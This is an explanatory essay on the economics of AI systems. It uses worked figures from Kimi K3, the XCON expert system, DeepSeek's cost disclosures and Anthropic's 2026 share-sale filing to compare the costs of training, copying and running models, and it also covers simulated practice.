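# The economics of copying and running trained AI systems, and of training them in simulation

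## Training, copying and running are three different costs

Training an artificial intelligence (AI) system such as a chatbot or a coding assistant is expensive, but the developer only has to do it once and can then copy the system cheaply, like any other computer file. A hospital that wants a second surgeon cannot copy the first one, so somebody has to spend a decade or more learning the job. This difference affects what expert work costs, how quickly the supply of it can grow, and what a hard-won skill is worth. Software can also practice in simulation. It can play a game or drive a virtual car far faster than a person could, in thousands of simulations at once, and so get years of practice in days.

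A copy of a trained AI system does no work until it is run, and running it costs money even if copying it is cheap. It therefore helps to consider the costs of training, copying and running separately.

A language model is essentially a very long calculation with billions or trillions of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. Training is the computation that sets these weights, which start out random. Software feeds in text as tokens, units of roughly three-quarters of an English word, and the model predicts each next token. The software measures how wrong the prediction was and adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved it. This repeats over trillions of tokens. Developers then usually add reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, in which the model attempts tasks, a program or a person scores the attempts, and software adjusts the weights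 based on the scores. All of this uses compute, the amount of calculation, which engineers count in FLOP (single arithmetic operations). The developer pays for training once per model, and training the largest models costs many millions of dollars.

Training produces a file of weights. Copying a model means duplicating that file exactly, so the copy has every ability of the original. Running a model, or inference, means loading the weights into chips and using them to produce output one token at a time. Every run takes chips and electricity. An instance is one running copy of a model working on a task.

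### Copying and running Kimi K3

Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, makes a good worked example because it is an open-weight model: anyone may download the weights and run them. The launch announcement, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026), gives its size as 2.8 trillion weights in a 4-bit format. Eight bits make a byte, so the file should come to

2.8 trillion × 4 ÷ 8 = 1.4 trillion bytes, or 1.4 terabytes.

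The real file is somewhat larger. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, put it at 1.56 terabytes on Hugging Face, where Moonshot published it. Part of the gap comes from the 4-bit format, which adds about 0.09 terabytes by attaching a small scaling number to every group of 32 weights. The rest presumably comes from components that Moonshot kept at higher precision. *Kimi K3*, a profile of the model by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, lists several of these, including the attention layers (which relate the tokens of a text to one another) and the part that processes images.

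Large cloud companies have long charged roughly 2.3 cents per gigabyte for a month of storage and 9 cents per gigabyte for sending data out. At those prices, storing a second copy of K3 costs about $36 a month and sending it to another data centre costs about $140, no matter how much K3 cost to train. The transfer takes about 21 minutes over a connection of 10 gigabits per second.

To run K3, its weights have to sit in the fast memory of the chips that do the calculating, and no single chip has room for them. According to Spheron, a company that rents out computing power, a machine with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips has 2,304 gigabytes of memory, enough for the weights and the working notes that the model keeps on each task. A machine with eight of the slightly older B200 chips has 1,536 gigabytes, which is about 25 gigabytes too little. K3 therefore needs at least 16 B200s, according to vLLM's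 *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), a release note from the makers of a widely used program for running language models.

This minimum depends much more on memory than on arithmetic. K3 divides most of its weights into 896 blocks ("experts") and uses only 16 of them for any one token, so about 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion weights are active at a time, by SemiAnalysis' figures. A common rule of thumb allows two FLOP per active weight, or roughly 208 billion FLOP per token, which is modest for chips of this class. But the next token may use different blocks, so all of them have to be kept in memory.

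K3 needs at least eight chips, and Moonshot recommends 64 or more for efficient service. Hyperstack, another cloud company, ran it on 32 Nvidia H100 chips, an older generation than recommended, for $64 an hour. The model was answering requests eleven minutes after engineers started the software. Running it continuously at $64 an hour would cost about $560,000 a year, and 34 minutes would cost as much as storing the file for a month.

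No supplier would give all those chips to a single customer. Once the weights are loaded, several instances can share them. vLLM's deployment guide *Kimi K3* describes a setup in which 16 AMD chips handle 48 requests at once. On 16 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, vLLM's engineers got 118 tokens a second for a single user, and 370 (about 280 English words) after adding a small helper model that drafts tokens for K3 to check. At the higher speed, one user receives about 1.3 million tokens an hour. Moonshot charges $15 per million output tokens, so it would earn about $20 an hour from that user, plus whatever the user pays for input. Renting 16 chips costs more than that. Even the older H100s come to $32 an hour at Hyperstack's rate of $2 an hour each. Moonshot's published price therefore only makes sense if many users share the chips.

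### Fixed cost, marginal cost and the doctor

Economists have standard terms for this structure. A fixed cost is what a producer pays once, however much it produces. The marginal cost is what each further unit costs. If F is the fixed cost, m the marginal cost and q the number of units sold, then

average cost = F ÷ q + m.

Suppose a developer spends $100 million on training a model, and each task the model performs takes $2 of chip time and electricity. The average cost per task, including training, is $102 for one million tasks, $3 for 100 million and $2.01 for 10 billion. As the number of tasks grows, the average approaches the $2 running cost, and it can fall below $2 only if running the model becomes cheaper.

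*AI and the Economy* (Zeytoon-Nejad, 2026) describes AI as capital with a substantial fixed cost of development and a low marginal cost of replication, and adds that a trained model can often serve millions of users at minimal additional cost. The first claim is right about copying the model file, but the second is too generous, at least for a model like K3, because serving millions of users takes a great many chips. Low marginal cost here means low compared with training or with a professional's fee, and whether it is low for a given task depends on how many tokens the task takes.

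The same formula applies to a doctor's education, but q has an upper limit. Training a doctor in the United States takes at least eleven years: four of college, four of medical school and three or more of supervised hospital work. As a round-number example, if that education costs $500,000 and the doctor handles 100,000 patient visits in a career, it adds $5 to each visit. Training more doctors to meet higher demand doesn't reduce the $5, because each new doctor needs the same education.

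On these invented figures, the doctor's own time is a bigger expense than the five dollars, though a doctor's pay partly reflects how few people have the training. Copying may therefore change the speed of supply most. A country short of a thousand doctors has to wait eleven years for the students who start today, while a company that wants a thousand more instances of a trained system has to find the chips to run them.

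Copying also changes how much is worth spending on training. The research group Epoch AI calls this property "train-once-deploy-many". Developers commonly train a leading model on tens of thousands of chips, while running an instance takes only a few dozen. Spending that much on training makes sense because every instance benefits from it, whereas nobody could justify spending on that scale to educate one person.

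Epoch AI takes this further and argues that AI should show increasing returns to scale, meaning that doubling compute should more than double output. The argument has two steps. Let T be the compute used for training and I the compute used for running.

- With a given model, twice the running compute means twice as many copies at work and so twice the output. Output is proportional to I.
- Developers can trade one kind of compute for the other. A better-trained model needs less running compute for the same result. If multiplying T by some factor x saves a factor of x^c in running compute, then output is proportional to I × T^c.

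Doubling both T and I therefore multiplies output by 2 × 2^c. Epoch AI's earlier work suggests that c is around 1, which would mean four times the output from twice the compute, but Epoch AI calls that value substantially uncertain. If c were 0.3, the multiple would be about 2.5, so output would still grow faster than compute. The trade also works only over a limited range, typically a few factors of ten, and the calculation leaves out any fall in the price of the output as more of it reaches the market.

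### Why the file is nonrival and the instance is not

A good is rival if one person's use of it leaves less for everyone else. A sandwich is rival, but its recipe is nonrival because any number of kitchens can follow it at once. The economist Paul Romer built a theory of growth on this distinction in *Endogenous Technological Change* (1990). He treated the making of a new design as a fixed cost, because a firm can reuse the finished instructions without paying to invent them again. He treated human skill as rival. Each person has a limited number of years to acquire skills, and those skills are lost when the person dies, whereas a design outlives its inventor.

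The weights of a trained model are a kind of design, and one company's use of the K3 file doesn't limit another's. Unlike a recipe or a blueprint, weights running on chips perform work that used to require a skilled person.

A running instance, by contrast, is a rival good, because nobody else can use the chip capacity it occupies. CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents out K3, needs at least eight chips for each loaded copy, so one of its 72-chip racks holds at most nine copies. A tenth needs another rack, with more electricity and cooling. Dozens of users can share one loaded copy, which makes the capacity go much further, but it is still limited, and users face slower answers or higher prices well before it runs out.

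Whoever pays to create a nonrival good cannot recover F if competitors push the price down to the marginal cost m. A developer can avoid this by keeping the weights secret and charging more than m. Moonshot instead publishes the weights of K3, and other companies run it on their own chips and sell access to it.

### Practice in simulation

Training data need not come from text that people have written. A model can also learn from simulated experience, meaning practice inside a computer model of a task or a world: a game, a virtual road, a mock office. The natural way to measure such practice is by the time it would have taken in reality. The speed-up is the simulated experience gained divided by the clock time it took, and it has two sources:

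speed-up = speed of each simulation × number of simulations in parallel.

If a driving simulator runs ten times faster than real traffic and a developer runs 1,000 copies at once, one real day produces 10 × 1,000 = 10,000 days of simulated driving, or about 27 years.

Those 27 years are not equivalent to 27 years of human experience. The thousand simulated cars all drive with more or less the same weights, so many of them will make the same mistake at once, and a human would need far fewer repetitions to learn from it. The speed-up measures how fast practice accumulates, not how much a model learns from each hour. Skills learned in simulation also lose some performance in the real world, a loss known as the sim-to-real gap. If a simulator models wet roads incorrectly, for example, the model will learn the wrong way to drive on them, and the speed-up means it will do so 10,000 times faster.

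Simulation and copying still reinforce each other. What a model learns in simulation goes into its weights, so every later copy has it from the start, whereas a medical school that finds a better way to teach surgery still has to teach it to each student. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the company's next model, K3.1 Pro, as K3 with much more training, including reinforcement learning across "hundreds of downstream domains". Moonshot paid for that training once. The model stayed in the same size class, so a copy costs about as much to store and send as before. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reports that the company put the new weights online as well, in November 2026.

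Evidence from the expert systems of the 1980s to the labour markets of 2026 bears on three questions. How much does one more expert cost, counting the chips and electricity as well as the file? How far can simulated practice shorten the time it takes to learn a skill, and how much of the skill carries over outside the simulator? What happens to the people who already have the skill?

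## XCON and the expert systems of the 1980s

Companies first tried to copy expertise on a commercial scale in the 1980s. They used expert systems, programs that give advice or make decisions in one specialised field by applying rules taken from human experts. The Computer History Museum's exhibit text *Expert Systems* (1985) describes programs with hundreds or thousands of if-then rules, which their builders worked out in conversation with experts. It reports that several hundred expert systems were in industrial use. The builders wrote every rule by hand, so interviews and rule-writing made up most of the fixed cost, as training does today.

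Donald Waterman's textbook *A Guide to Expert Systems* (1986) made the economic case that artificial expertise is permanent, consistent, affordable, and easy to transfer and document, whereas human expertise is perishable, unpredictable, expensive, and hard to transfer or document. People need years of education to pass on knowledge, but computers can do it by copying a file. In *The Fifth Generation* (1983), Edward Feigenbaum, the Stanford computer scientist who did most to promote the field, and the writer Pamela McCorduck went further, arguing that knowledge held in machines would become a source of national wealth.

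Waterman also listed people's advantages over expert systems: they are creative, adapt to new situations, and have broad knowledge and common sense. Those advantages mattered a great deal, even with XCON, the field's best-known success.

### How XCON configured a computer

John McDermott at Carnegie Mellon University built XCON, also called R1, for the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation. Digital let customers pick their own parts, so most of the systems it sold were one of a kind. Somebody had to check that each order was complete and work out where each part went. Digital had tried several times to automate this with conventional programs and failed.

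XCON first configured orders for the VAX-11/780, a computer that filled several cabinets. Digital supported about 420 components for it, and a typical order contained about 90. The program read each order, added any missing parts and produced diagrams for the technicians who assembled the machine.

An expert system like XCON keeps its rules in one memory and the facts of the current case in another, called working memory. A program called the engine compares the two, finds the rules whose conditions hold, and carries out ("fires") one of them. This changes the working memory, so different rules may now apply, and the engine repeats the cycle until nothing is left to do. McDermott (1980), in *R1*, gives four linked rules for power supplies. Simplified, they are:

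- If a module in a cabinet needs a power supply and the order has none left, add one of the right voltage and frequency.
- If a module needs a power supply and one is available, install it.
- If the module is a Unibus adaptor (which connects peripheral devices) and a power supply is available but the regulator it needs is not, add the regulator to the order.
- If the module is a Unibus adaptor and both parts are available, install both.

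If a customer orders a Unibus adaptor but forgets the power supply and regulator, the engine adds the supply, then the regulator, and then installs the two together. Once the supply is on the order, the general installation rule also applies, and firing it would leave the adaptor without a regulator. The engine avoids this by firing the more specific rule when two compete. McDermott used this method throughout, with general rules for ordinary cases and more specific rules for exceptions. An average order took about 1,050 rule firings and two and a half minutes of computer time.

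### The knowledge acquisition bottleneck

The engine was simple. Finding out what the rules should be was much harder.

McDermott spent five or six days learning the job from Digital's staff, read two manuals, and wrote a prototype that could configure simple orders. It had about 250 rules and took three person-months. In *The Formative Years* (1981), his history of the project, he recalls guessing that the prototype held about half the knowledge the program needed. Five months later the program had about 750 rules, so the prototype had held about a third.

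The program mostly lacked knowledge of exceptions. The experts could easily describe the stages of the job, and when McDermott pressed them for special cases, they typically assured him that he had heard everything relevant. But when they looked at the program's diagrams, they saw at once what was wrong. The missing conditions usually seemed obvious once somebody had explained them. McDermott suspected that configurers store their knowledge in a way that makes such conditions very hard to recall without a concrete case.

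Running the program took minutes and copying it was trivial, but extracting the knowledge took months of work by experts and by specialists who could turn their answers into rules. Feigenbaum had already identified this extraction as the field's bottleneck, and "knowledge acquisition bottleneck" became the standard name for it.

It was also hard to tell when the work was finished. On 20 sample orders, about a third of XCON's rules fired every time and another third never fired. Testing can easily fail to reveal that a rule is missing if it matters only once in several hundred orders. Digital's formal test in late 1979 used 50 orders, and six experts spent an hour or more on most of them. They found 12 mistakes, all easy to fix, and judged the program good enough to replace human configurers.

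The program also did well at first in the factory. By April 1980 it had configured more than 300 further orders, and experts had rejected only nine of the results. Digital then extended it to all its US assembly plants, and orders were becoming more complex. From May to December, plant staff filed problem reports on about 40% of orders. McDermott found five causes, each accounting for roughly the same number of reports. Two of them, bad input and confusion by the person reporting, were not the program's fault. The other three, wrong component data, wrong rules and missing rules, therefore affected roughly 24% of all orders. Digital had expected the error rate to fall below 10% soon after the test.

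The VAX task was a favourable case, and McDermott called it "a perfect size". Digital's older PDP-11 line had vaguer constraints and more than ten times as many components, and he thought the project would probably have failed if he had started there. In *Expert Systems*, Cowan (2001) examined the same problem from an economic perspective, comparing the artisan, the repairer and the strategist. Cowan argued that some expertise can go into an expert system almost whole, some only in part, and some basically not at all with the technology of the day.

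### What it cost to keep XCON current

XCON's rule base changed size as follows:

| Date | Rules | What had happened |
|---|---|---|
| April 1979 | 250 | Prototype for simple orders |
| September 1979 | 750 | Experts had corrected its output for five months |
| June 1980 | 500 | Carnegie Mellon had rewritten it to remove redundancy |
| December 1980 | 850 | New functions and missing knowledge added |
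| About 1983 | 2,500 | In use for all VAX-11 systems made in the US |
| 1987 | 6,200 | Seven years of regular use |

The count for about 1983 comes from Stephen Polit, who worked on artificial intelligence at Digital. According to KubeDojo's online history *The Rule-Based Fortune*, a 1984 paper by McDermott and Judith Bachant of Digital gave a higher count of 3,300 rules in November 1983, along with 5,500 component descriptions.

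By 1987 about half of XCON's rules changed every year, which is roughly 3,100 rules, or a dozen every working day. Digital kept bringing out new products, and each one could require new rules or make old ones wrong. Years of piecemeal additions had left the program hard to change, so Digital was rewriting it in RIME, a new language designed to make maintenance easier.

McDermott estimated that it took less than one person-year to develop XCON to the point where it could replace human configurers. The support group that Digital set up in 1980 had 12 members: a manager, three people to collect component data, five to maintain and extend the rules, and three to fit the program into the plants' work. At full strength, the group put in more than twelve times the original labour every year, although some of that work went into extending XCON to new machines.

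In *R1 And Beyond*, Polit recalls that XCON's maintainers at Digital needed about a year and a lot of help from Carnegie Mellon before they could take over. Digital later set up a fourteen-week course followed by a nine-month apprenticeship. Each new maintainer therefore needed about a year of training, even though Digital could copy XCON itself like any other file.

Polit thought maintenance "probably represents the largest cost" of an expert system. This is a serious problem for Waterman's claim that artificial expertise is permanent. The file lasts, but the expertise in it goes out of date. In the terms of the earlier cost formula, the fixed cost F becomes a smaller part of each task's cost the longer the system runs. Upkeep does not shrink in this way. If it costs U a year and the system does n tasks a year, it adds

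U ÷ n

to the cost of every task for as long as the system is in use.

XCON was probably still a good investment. According to a Middlesex University course page, *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, it had processed 80,000 orders by 1986 with 95–98% accuracy and was saving Digital an estimated $25 million a year. If it processed those orders over seven years, it averaged about 11,400 a year, and the saving was around $2,200 per order, or less if 1986 was busier than average. The $25 million estimate is second-hand, and it is unclear whether it excludes the cost of upkeep. Even so, that amount would have paid for a support group many times the size of the first one.

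### Why cheap copies did not make expertise abundant

Digital barely needed the copies. In August 1980 it moved XCON to a VAX, on which an order took about 15 minutes. One machine running day and night could have handled 96 orders a day, or about 35,000 a year, which is three times the average volume up to 1986. (Later orders may have taken longer, but Digital was also working on a much faster version of the engine.)

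Other companies had even less use for a copy, because the rules described Digital's components. A rival computer maker would have had to interview its own experts and write its own rules, and a hospital or a bank could have reused little beyond the engine. Developers therefore had to pay the fixed cost again for every new task, and each task had a small market. A second copy of XCON would mostly have sat idle, unlike a second copy of a good doctor, which would be valuable because there are patients everywhere.

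A broader rule base would have helped, but narrowness was often part of why these systems worked. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, attributed many of the successes to a narrow focus and warned that the programs had less breadth and flexibility than human experts. XCON broke its job into dozens of subtasks but had only names for them, with no description of their purpose. It also lacked the general knowledge of electricity and cabinets that an engineer can fall back on when faced with an unfamiliar part. Such systems were brittle, meaning they could fail badly on a case just outside their rules.

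XCON was sometimes unhelpful even when its rules were correct. In July 1980 a plant manager complained that it always added missing parts to incomplete orders, which McDermott had regarded as one of its main purposes. The plant normally assembled what it could from the original order while someone asked the customer about the rest, so XCON's diagrams showed a machine that the plant was not yet going to build. About 20% of orders were incomplete. Fixing the problem took less than a person-month, but a human configurer would have needed only a short conversation to learn the plant's practice.

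### What learned models changed

One way around the bottleneck was to have programs work out rules from examples of experts' decisions, instead of asking the experts for the rules. The British computer scientist Donald Michie reviewed such programs in *Current Developments in Artificial Intelligence and Expert Systems*. Modern training takes this idea much further, and nobody has to state the rules or even know them.

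Learning from data removed most of the bottleneck and most of the narrowness. One trained model can be used to draft a contract, fix a program and explain a blood test, so a single fixed cost covers a very large market and there is work for the extra copies. Learned models are also less brittle, and can usually produce a reasonable answer in a case that nobody planned for. That answer may still be wrong, and a fluent wrong answer can be harder to spot than a missing cable in a diagram.

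Experts still supply knowledge, often by correcting output, as Digital's did. Ganuthula and Balaraman (2025), in *The Paradox of Professional Input*, argue that professionals who work with AI make their unspoken knowledge explicit and may thereby speed up the automation of their own jobs. This is a perspective paper, so the claim is more a hypothesis than a finding, but it is a fairly good description of the experts who checked XCON's diagrams.

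A trained model still needs upkeep because its weights reflect the world up to the time of its training, and laws, prices and products change afterwards. The developer can train the model further, or users can give it current documents with each task, which uses extra tokens every time. Somebody has to keep those documents accurate. If Digital had used a modern model to configure its computers, it would still have needed the three people who collected component data.

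Upkeep has become harder in one respect. When XCON made a mistake, McDermott could usually find the rule responsible, copy it and add a condition. Nobody can reliably do the same with trillions of weights. But a developer can now spread the cost of an update over far more work, because everyone who uses the new weights benefits. For general knowledge, n is enormous and U ÷ n can be tiny, although for one factory's parts list or one hospital's procedures, n is about as small as it was for Digital.

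## Anthropic and DeepSeek: what developers spend on training and on running models

Spreading the cost of an update over millions of users only helps a developer that can pay for the update and for the chips needed to serve those users. Most developers keep both costs private. In December 2024, the Chinese developer DeepSeek published a cost for training a model, and about two months later it published a cost for running its models for one day. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, made its accounts public in October 2026, when it applied to sell shares to the public.

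### DeepSeek's training run and one day of service

DeepSeek estimated the cost of training its V3 model at $5.576 million, based on 2.788 million hours on Nvidia's H800 chips at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. Pandaily's *DeepSeek Discloses A Theoretical Cost-Profit Ratio of 545%* describes this as 1–5% of the cost of similar products.

The number of hours is easy to check. Training takes roughly six FLOP per active weight per token, three times as many as running, because the software also has to work out how to adjust each weight. V3 has 37 billion active weights, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so it needed about

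6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

In 16-bit arithmetic, an H800 can do at most about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP a second, so 2.788 million chip-hours could have delivered about 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. DeepSeek would have needed a third of that, which is a realistic share for a well-run training job. It did much of the arithmetic in a faster 8-bit format, so it actually used a smaller share of the chips' maximum speed. The $5.6 million figure, which covers one successful run, is therefore believable.

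The account of running costs covers 24 hours in late February 2025. DeepSeek was serving V3 and R1, a model it had made from V3 with reinforcement learning. According to The Decoder, it used an average of 226.75 machines with eight H800 chips each. At the same rent of $2 an hour, that comes to

226.75 × 8 × 24 × $2 = $87,072.

In that time the models read 608 billion tokens and wrote 168 billion. DeepSeek had already processed and stored 342 billion of the input tokens, for which it charges less. Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6* lists R1's prices, which give this theoretical revenue:

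| Tokens | Price per million | Revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 342 billion stored input tokens | $0.14 | $48,000 |
| 266 billion new input tokens | $0.55 | $146,000 |
| 168 billion output tokens | $2.19 | $368,000 |
| Total | | $562,000 |

DeepSeek's own total was $562,027, so the revenue sum checks out as well.

The cost per token is low because many requests share each machine. One machine could generate about 14,800 tokens a second, while each user received 20 to 22, so at full speed it served around 700 requests at once. At that speed, a machine that cost $16 an hour generated 53 million tokens an hour, or about 30 cents per million tokens, while DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million.

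With these figures, running costs overtake the cost of the training run after

$5,576,000 ÷ $87,072 ≈ 64 days,

and the theoretical profit of $474,955 a day repays the training run in

$5,576,000 ÷ $474,955 ≈ 12 days.

DeepSeek's headline ratio of 545% is this daily profit divided by the daily cost. Companies more often report gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of providing the service. On these figures, it would be about 85%.

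The 12-day estimate is much too optimistic. DeepSeek said that its actual revenue was substantially lower, according to The News' *DeepSeek boasts 545% daily profitability potential*. It charged less for V3 than for R1, gave discounts at night, and let people use its website and app for free. It needed about 15% of the theoretical revenue to pay for the chips. If it collected a third of the theoretical revenue, which is only a guess, it would have taken 56 days to recover the cost of the training run.

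The costs are also incomplete, since neither figure includes salaries. The $5.6 million also leaves out the research and experiments before the final run, and the extra training that turned V3 into R1. Some machines were used for both running models and research, because DeepSeek switched them to research and training at night, when fewer people were using its models.

### Which "cost of training"?

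"The cost of training a model" can mean the final run alone, all the computing used to develop the model, or the whole research budget, including staff and data. These amounts differ a lot. Before the final run, developers test ideas on smaller models, generate training data, and train models they never release.

*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimated the difference for three developers. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, doesn't publish the breakdown, so its figures come from an earlier Epoch AI estimate. MiniMax and Z.ai, two smaller Chinese companies, disclosed their spending on research computing when they listed shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. The last column is the product of the two before it.

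| Developer | Period | All research compute | Share for final runs | Final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | about $480 million |
| MiniMax | October 2024 – September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | about $32 million |
| Z.ai | July 2024 – June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | about $27 million |

For the two Chinese companies, Denain and Wu had to work out the cost of the final runs from the models themselves. They estimated the FLOP that each model needed and converted it to money:

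cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per chip-hour × utilisation) × rent per chip-hour.

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that a real job achieves. The article assumes 15–35% utilisation for most training and chip rental at $1.50 to $3 an hour, which together allow nearly a fivefold difference between the lowest and highest cost. For reinforcement learning, it gives a utilisation range of 5–20% in the main text but 1–10% in the appendix. MiniMax's share also depends heavily on its video models, whose training compute is especially uncertain. Excluding them lowers the share to about 12%, which is a lower bound because the total still includes the research behind them.

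The exact percentages therefore don't mean much, but only a very large error would turn any of these shares into a majority. If DeepSeek's share was similar, its $5.6 million training run would be part of a research computing bill of $25 million to $58 million. At the theoretical profit, DeepSeek would have needed 52 to 122 days to earn back that bill.

It isn't obvious how much research spending to attribute to one model, because many experiments fail and the successful ones often help later models too. The $5.6 million figure for V3 leaves out research entirely, so it understates the model's cost, but including all the research would overstate it. Denain and Wu also point out that a company that learns from the leaders which ideas work could skip many experiments and spend a larger share of its budget on final runs. MiniMax fits this prediction, but Z.ai doesn't, and three companies are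 too few to settle the question.

Final training runs account for an even smaller share of computing when serving customers is included. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI divided its computing about evenly between research and serving in 2025, after giving more to research in 2024. If final runs still took about a tenth of research computing, they took about 5% of OpenAI's total.

### What Anthropic's accounts show

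Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document that a company files before it sells shares in the United States, appeared on 26 October. An amendment a week later added figures for the third quarter. The amounts below are in billions of dollars. Most come from *Anthropic*, a profile by the private-company research firm Sacra, and the total expenses come from Nolan's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026).

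| | April–June 2026 | July–September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 11.555 | 16.956 |
| Compute and infrastructure | about 5.6 | 9.863 |
| All operating expenses | 10.6 | 17.5 |
| Operating profit or loss | +0.974 | −0.567 |

Anthropic spent about $107 million a day on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter. DeepSeek's widely cited training estimate of $5.6 million equals about an hour and a quarter of that spending.

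Anthropic also reported a net loss of $23.3 billion for the quarter. Of this, $21.9 billion came from non-cash changes in the accounting value of convertible notes and similar financing. *Anthropic's spending exposes AI's profit problem* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) instead attributes the loss largely to computing costs. The operating loss is a much better guide to the business, although it includes $2.0 billion in non-cash charges for a programme that matches employees' donations.

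Sacra warns that the $9.863 billion expense line includes both the chips used to serve customers and the chips Anthropic uses for research and training. The 42% of revenue left after subtracting it is therefore not a gross margin. The margin on serving customers should be higher, but the accounts in this form don't show how much higher.

### The 85% margin

A much higher figure, 85%, circulated after the filing, including in the headline of Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*. 许's *SemiAnalysis解读Anthropic招股书*, a Chinese account of a discussion among SemiAnalysis analysts, explains that this is the gross margin on inference, which counts the cost of running models for customers but leaves out research, training and most salaries. The analysts compared it with a "compute margin" of 41%, which presumably also counts research chips. 许 warns against confusing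 the two or reading either as the whole company's profit margin.

Other evidence makes a figure in this region plausible. The analysts said that each megawatt of chips used for inference now brings Anthropic more than $60 million in revenue, up from about $16 million a year earlier. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis, whom Tunguz quotes, puts the cost of a megawatt at $10–15 million, which would leave a margin of 75–83%. *I'm guessing Opus 4.8 to be based on the same pretrain*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates a margin of 83–89% from hardware costs, although the estimate relies on a guess about the size of Anthropic's models.

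Both the LessWrong estimate and the comparison with DeepSeek use list prices, but many of Anthropic's customers don't pay those prices. Subscriptions brought in 21% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and large customers negotiate discounts. More than 40% of revenue comes through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Strauss and O'Reilly (2026) complain in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* that Anthropic doesn't disclose what it pays each of these companies or earns through each.

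The margin matters because it decides how the $9.863 billion divides. DeLong describes an earlier SemiAnalysis estimate, according to which Anthropic's inference margin rose from about 38% to over 70% within a year. Applying 70% and 85% to all third-quarter revenue gives:

| Margin on running | Cost of running for customers | Left for research, training and other infrastructure |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | $5.1 billion | $4.8 billion |
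| 85% | $2.5 billion | $7.3 billion |

So serving customers accounted for perhaps a quarter to a half of Anthropic's computing bill. The lower end is less certain than it looks, because the analysts gave their 85% figure before the third-quarter accounts came out, and chips were unusually expensive for Anthropic that quarter.

If the 85% figure is about right, Anthropic kept around $14.4 billion after paying to run its models. It spent $7.3 billion on other computing and $7.7 billion on everything else, resulting in the operating loss. Patel describes the same pattern with smaller numbers, where $10 of inference capacity earns $50 and the developer puts the profit into training.

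In 2024 Anthropic spent $1.94 on computing for every dollar of revenue, according to Tunguz. By the second quarter of 2026 its revenue was almost 15 times that of a year earlier, while its spending on compute and infrastructure had quadrupled. SemiAnalysis puts the margin on additional revenue at close to 90%, so the marginal cost m in the earlier formula would be only 10–15% of the price.

### When running costs become fixed costs

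The cost formula counts running a model as a marginal cost, which a producer can avoid by producing less. A customer who pays by the token can avoid this cost by using fewer tokens, but a developer that has signed contracts for its chips can avoid much less of it.

By November 2026 Anthropic had promised to pay about $895.4 billion, nearly all of it for compute and infrastructure. About half is due before 2031 and nearly all the rest between 2031 and 2045. Anthropic owes $69.8 billion in the twelve months from the end of September 2026, slightly more than four times its third-quarter revenue. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports an estimated $150–175 billion in compute payments not included in the $895.4 billion.

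Anthropic's customers have committed to spending far less than the company has committed to spending on chips. Most of them pay for what they use, and Anthropic's contracts for future revenue came to $13.8 billion. As Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, the company has to pay for its chips even if the customers leave.

Anthropic can stay flexible by renting chips at short notice, but this is expensive. According to the amended filing quoted in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026), such compute cost $5.0 billion, about half of the quarter's computing bill, and was a main reason for the third-quarter loss. The filing also says it cost "significantly more" than capacity under multi-year contracts. Anthropic plans to replace it with long-term capacity as new data centres open, which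 will lower the cost of each chip but make it harder to stop paying.

Jeremie Eliahou Ontiveros of SemiAnalysis was fairly relaxed about the commitments. He said some of the contracts with cloud companies bind Anthropic for only 90 days, and he expected the company to have about $200 billion in cash after selling shares. However, he was discussing a total of $500–600 billion, before the amendment gave the larger total.

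Once a developer has paid for a chip, it loses money on every hour that the chip sits idle. This is why DeepSeek runs research at night and why some developers sell their quiet hours at a discount. In the short run, answering one more question on an idle machine costs little more than the electricity. When all the machines are busy, the developer has to rent another at the short-notice price. The marginal cost of a digital expert therefore depends on the time of day and on how well the developer forecast demand.

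### Prices fall and bills rise

The price of a fixed level of ability has fallen quickly. *The moat is moot* (Nicolas, 2026) cites two estimates. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz put the fall at about tenfold a year in 2024, and Epoch AI put it at about thirteenfold in 2025. The price of output at the level of GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, fell from $60 per million tokens in 2021 to 6 cents in 2024, a factor of 1,000. At tenfold a year, a task that costs $2 today would cost 2 cents in two years.

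The fall comes partly from better chips, partly from smaller models that match older, larger ones, and partly from software. *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* (Shan, Quilici and Chen, 2026) reports a hundredfold improvement in the performance of DeepSeek's V4 model within 26 days, presumably because the software was far from ready on the first day. Sellers can also cut their margins, so a falling price doesn't prove that the cost of running models has fallen equally fast.

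The best available model can still cost much more than an older one. In autumn 2026, Anthropic charged $10 per million output tokens for Sonnet 5.5, $20 for Opus 5.5 and $50 for Fable 5.1. Fable 5.1's price was 23 times what DeepSeek charged for R1 in early 2025. People pay it because Fable 5.1 can do work that R1 couldn't.

Token prices are also an unreliable measure of cost. *Anthropic IPO Preview* notes that recent Claude models split the same text into about 30% more tokens. At an unchanged price of $10 per million tokens, text that used to cost $10 now costs $13. A better model may still be cheaper per task if it needs fewer attempts.

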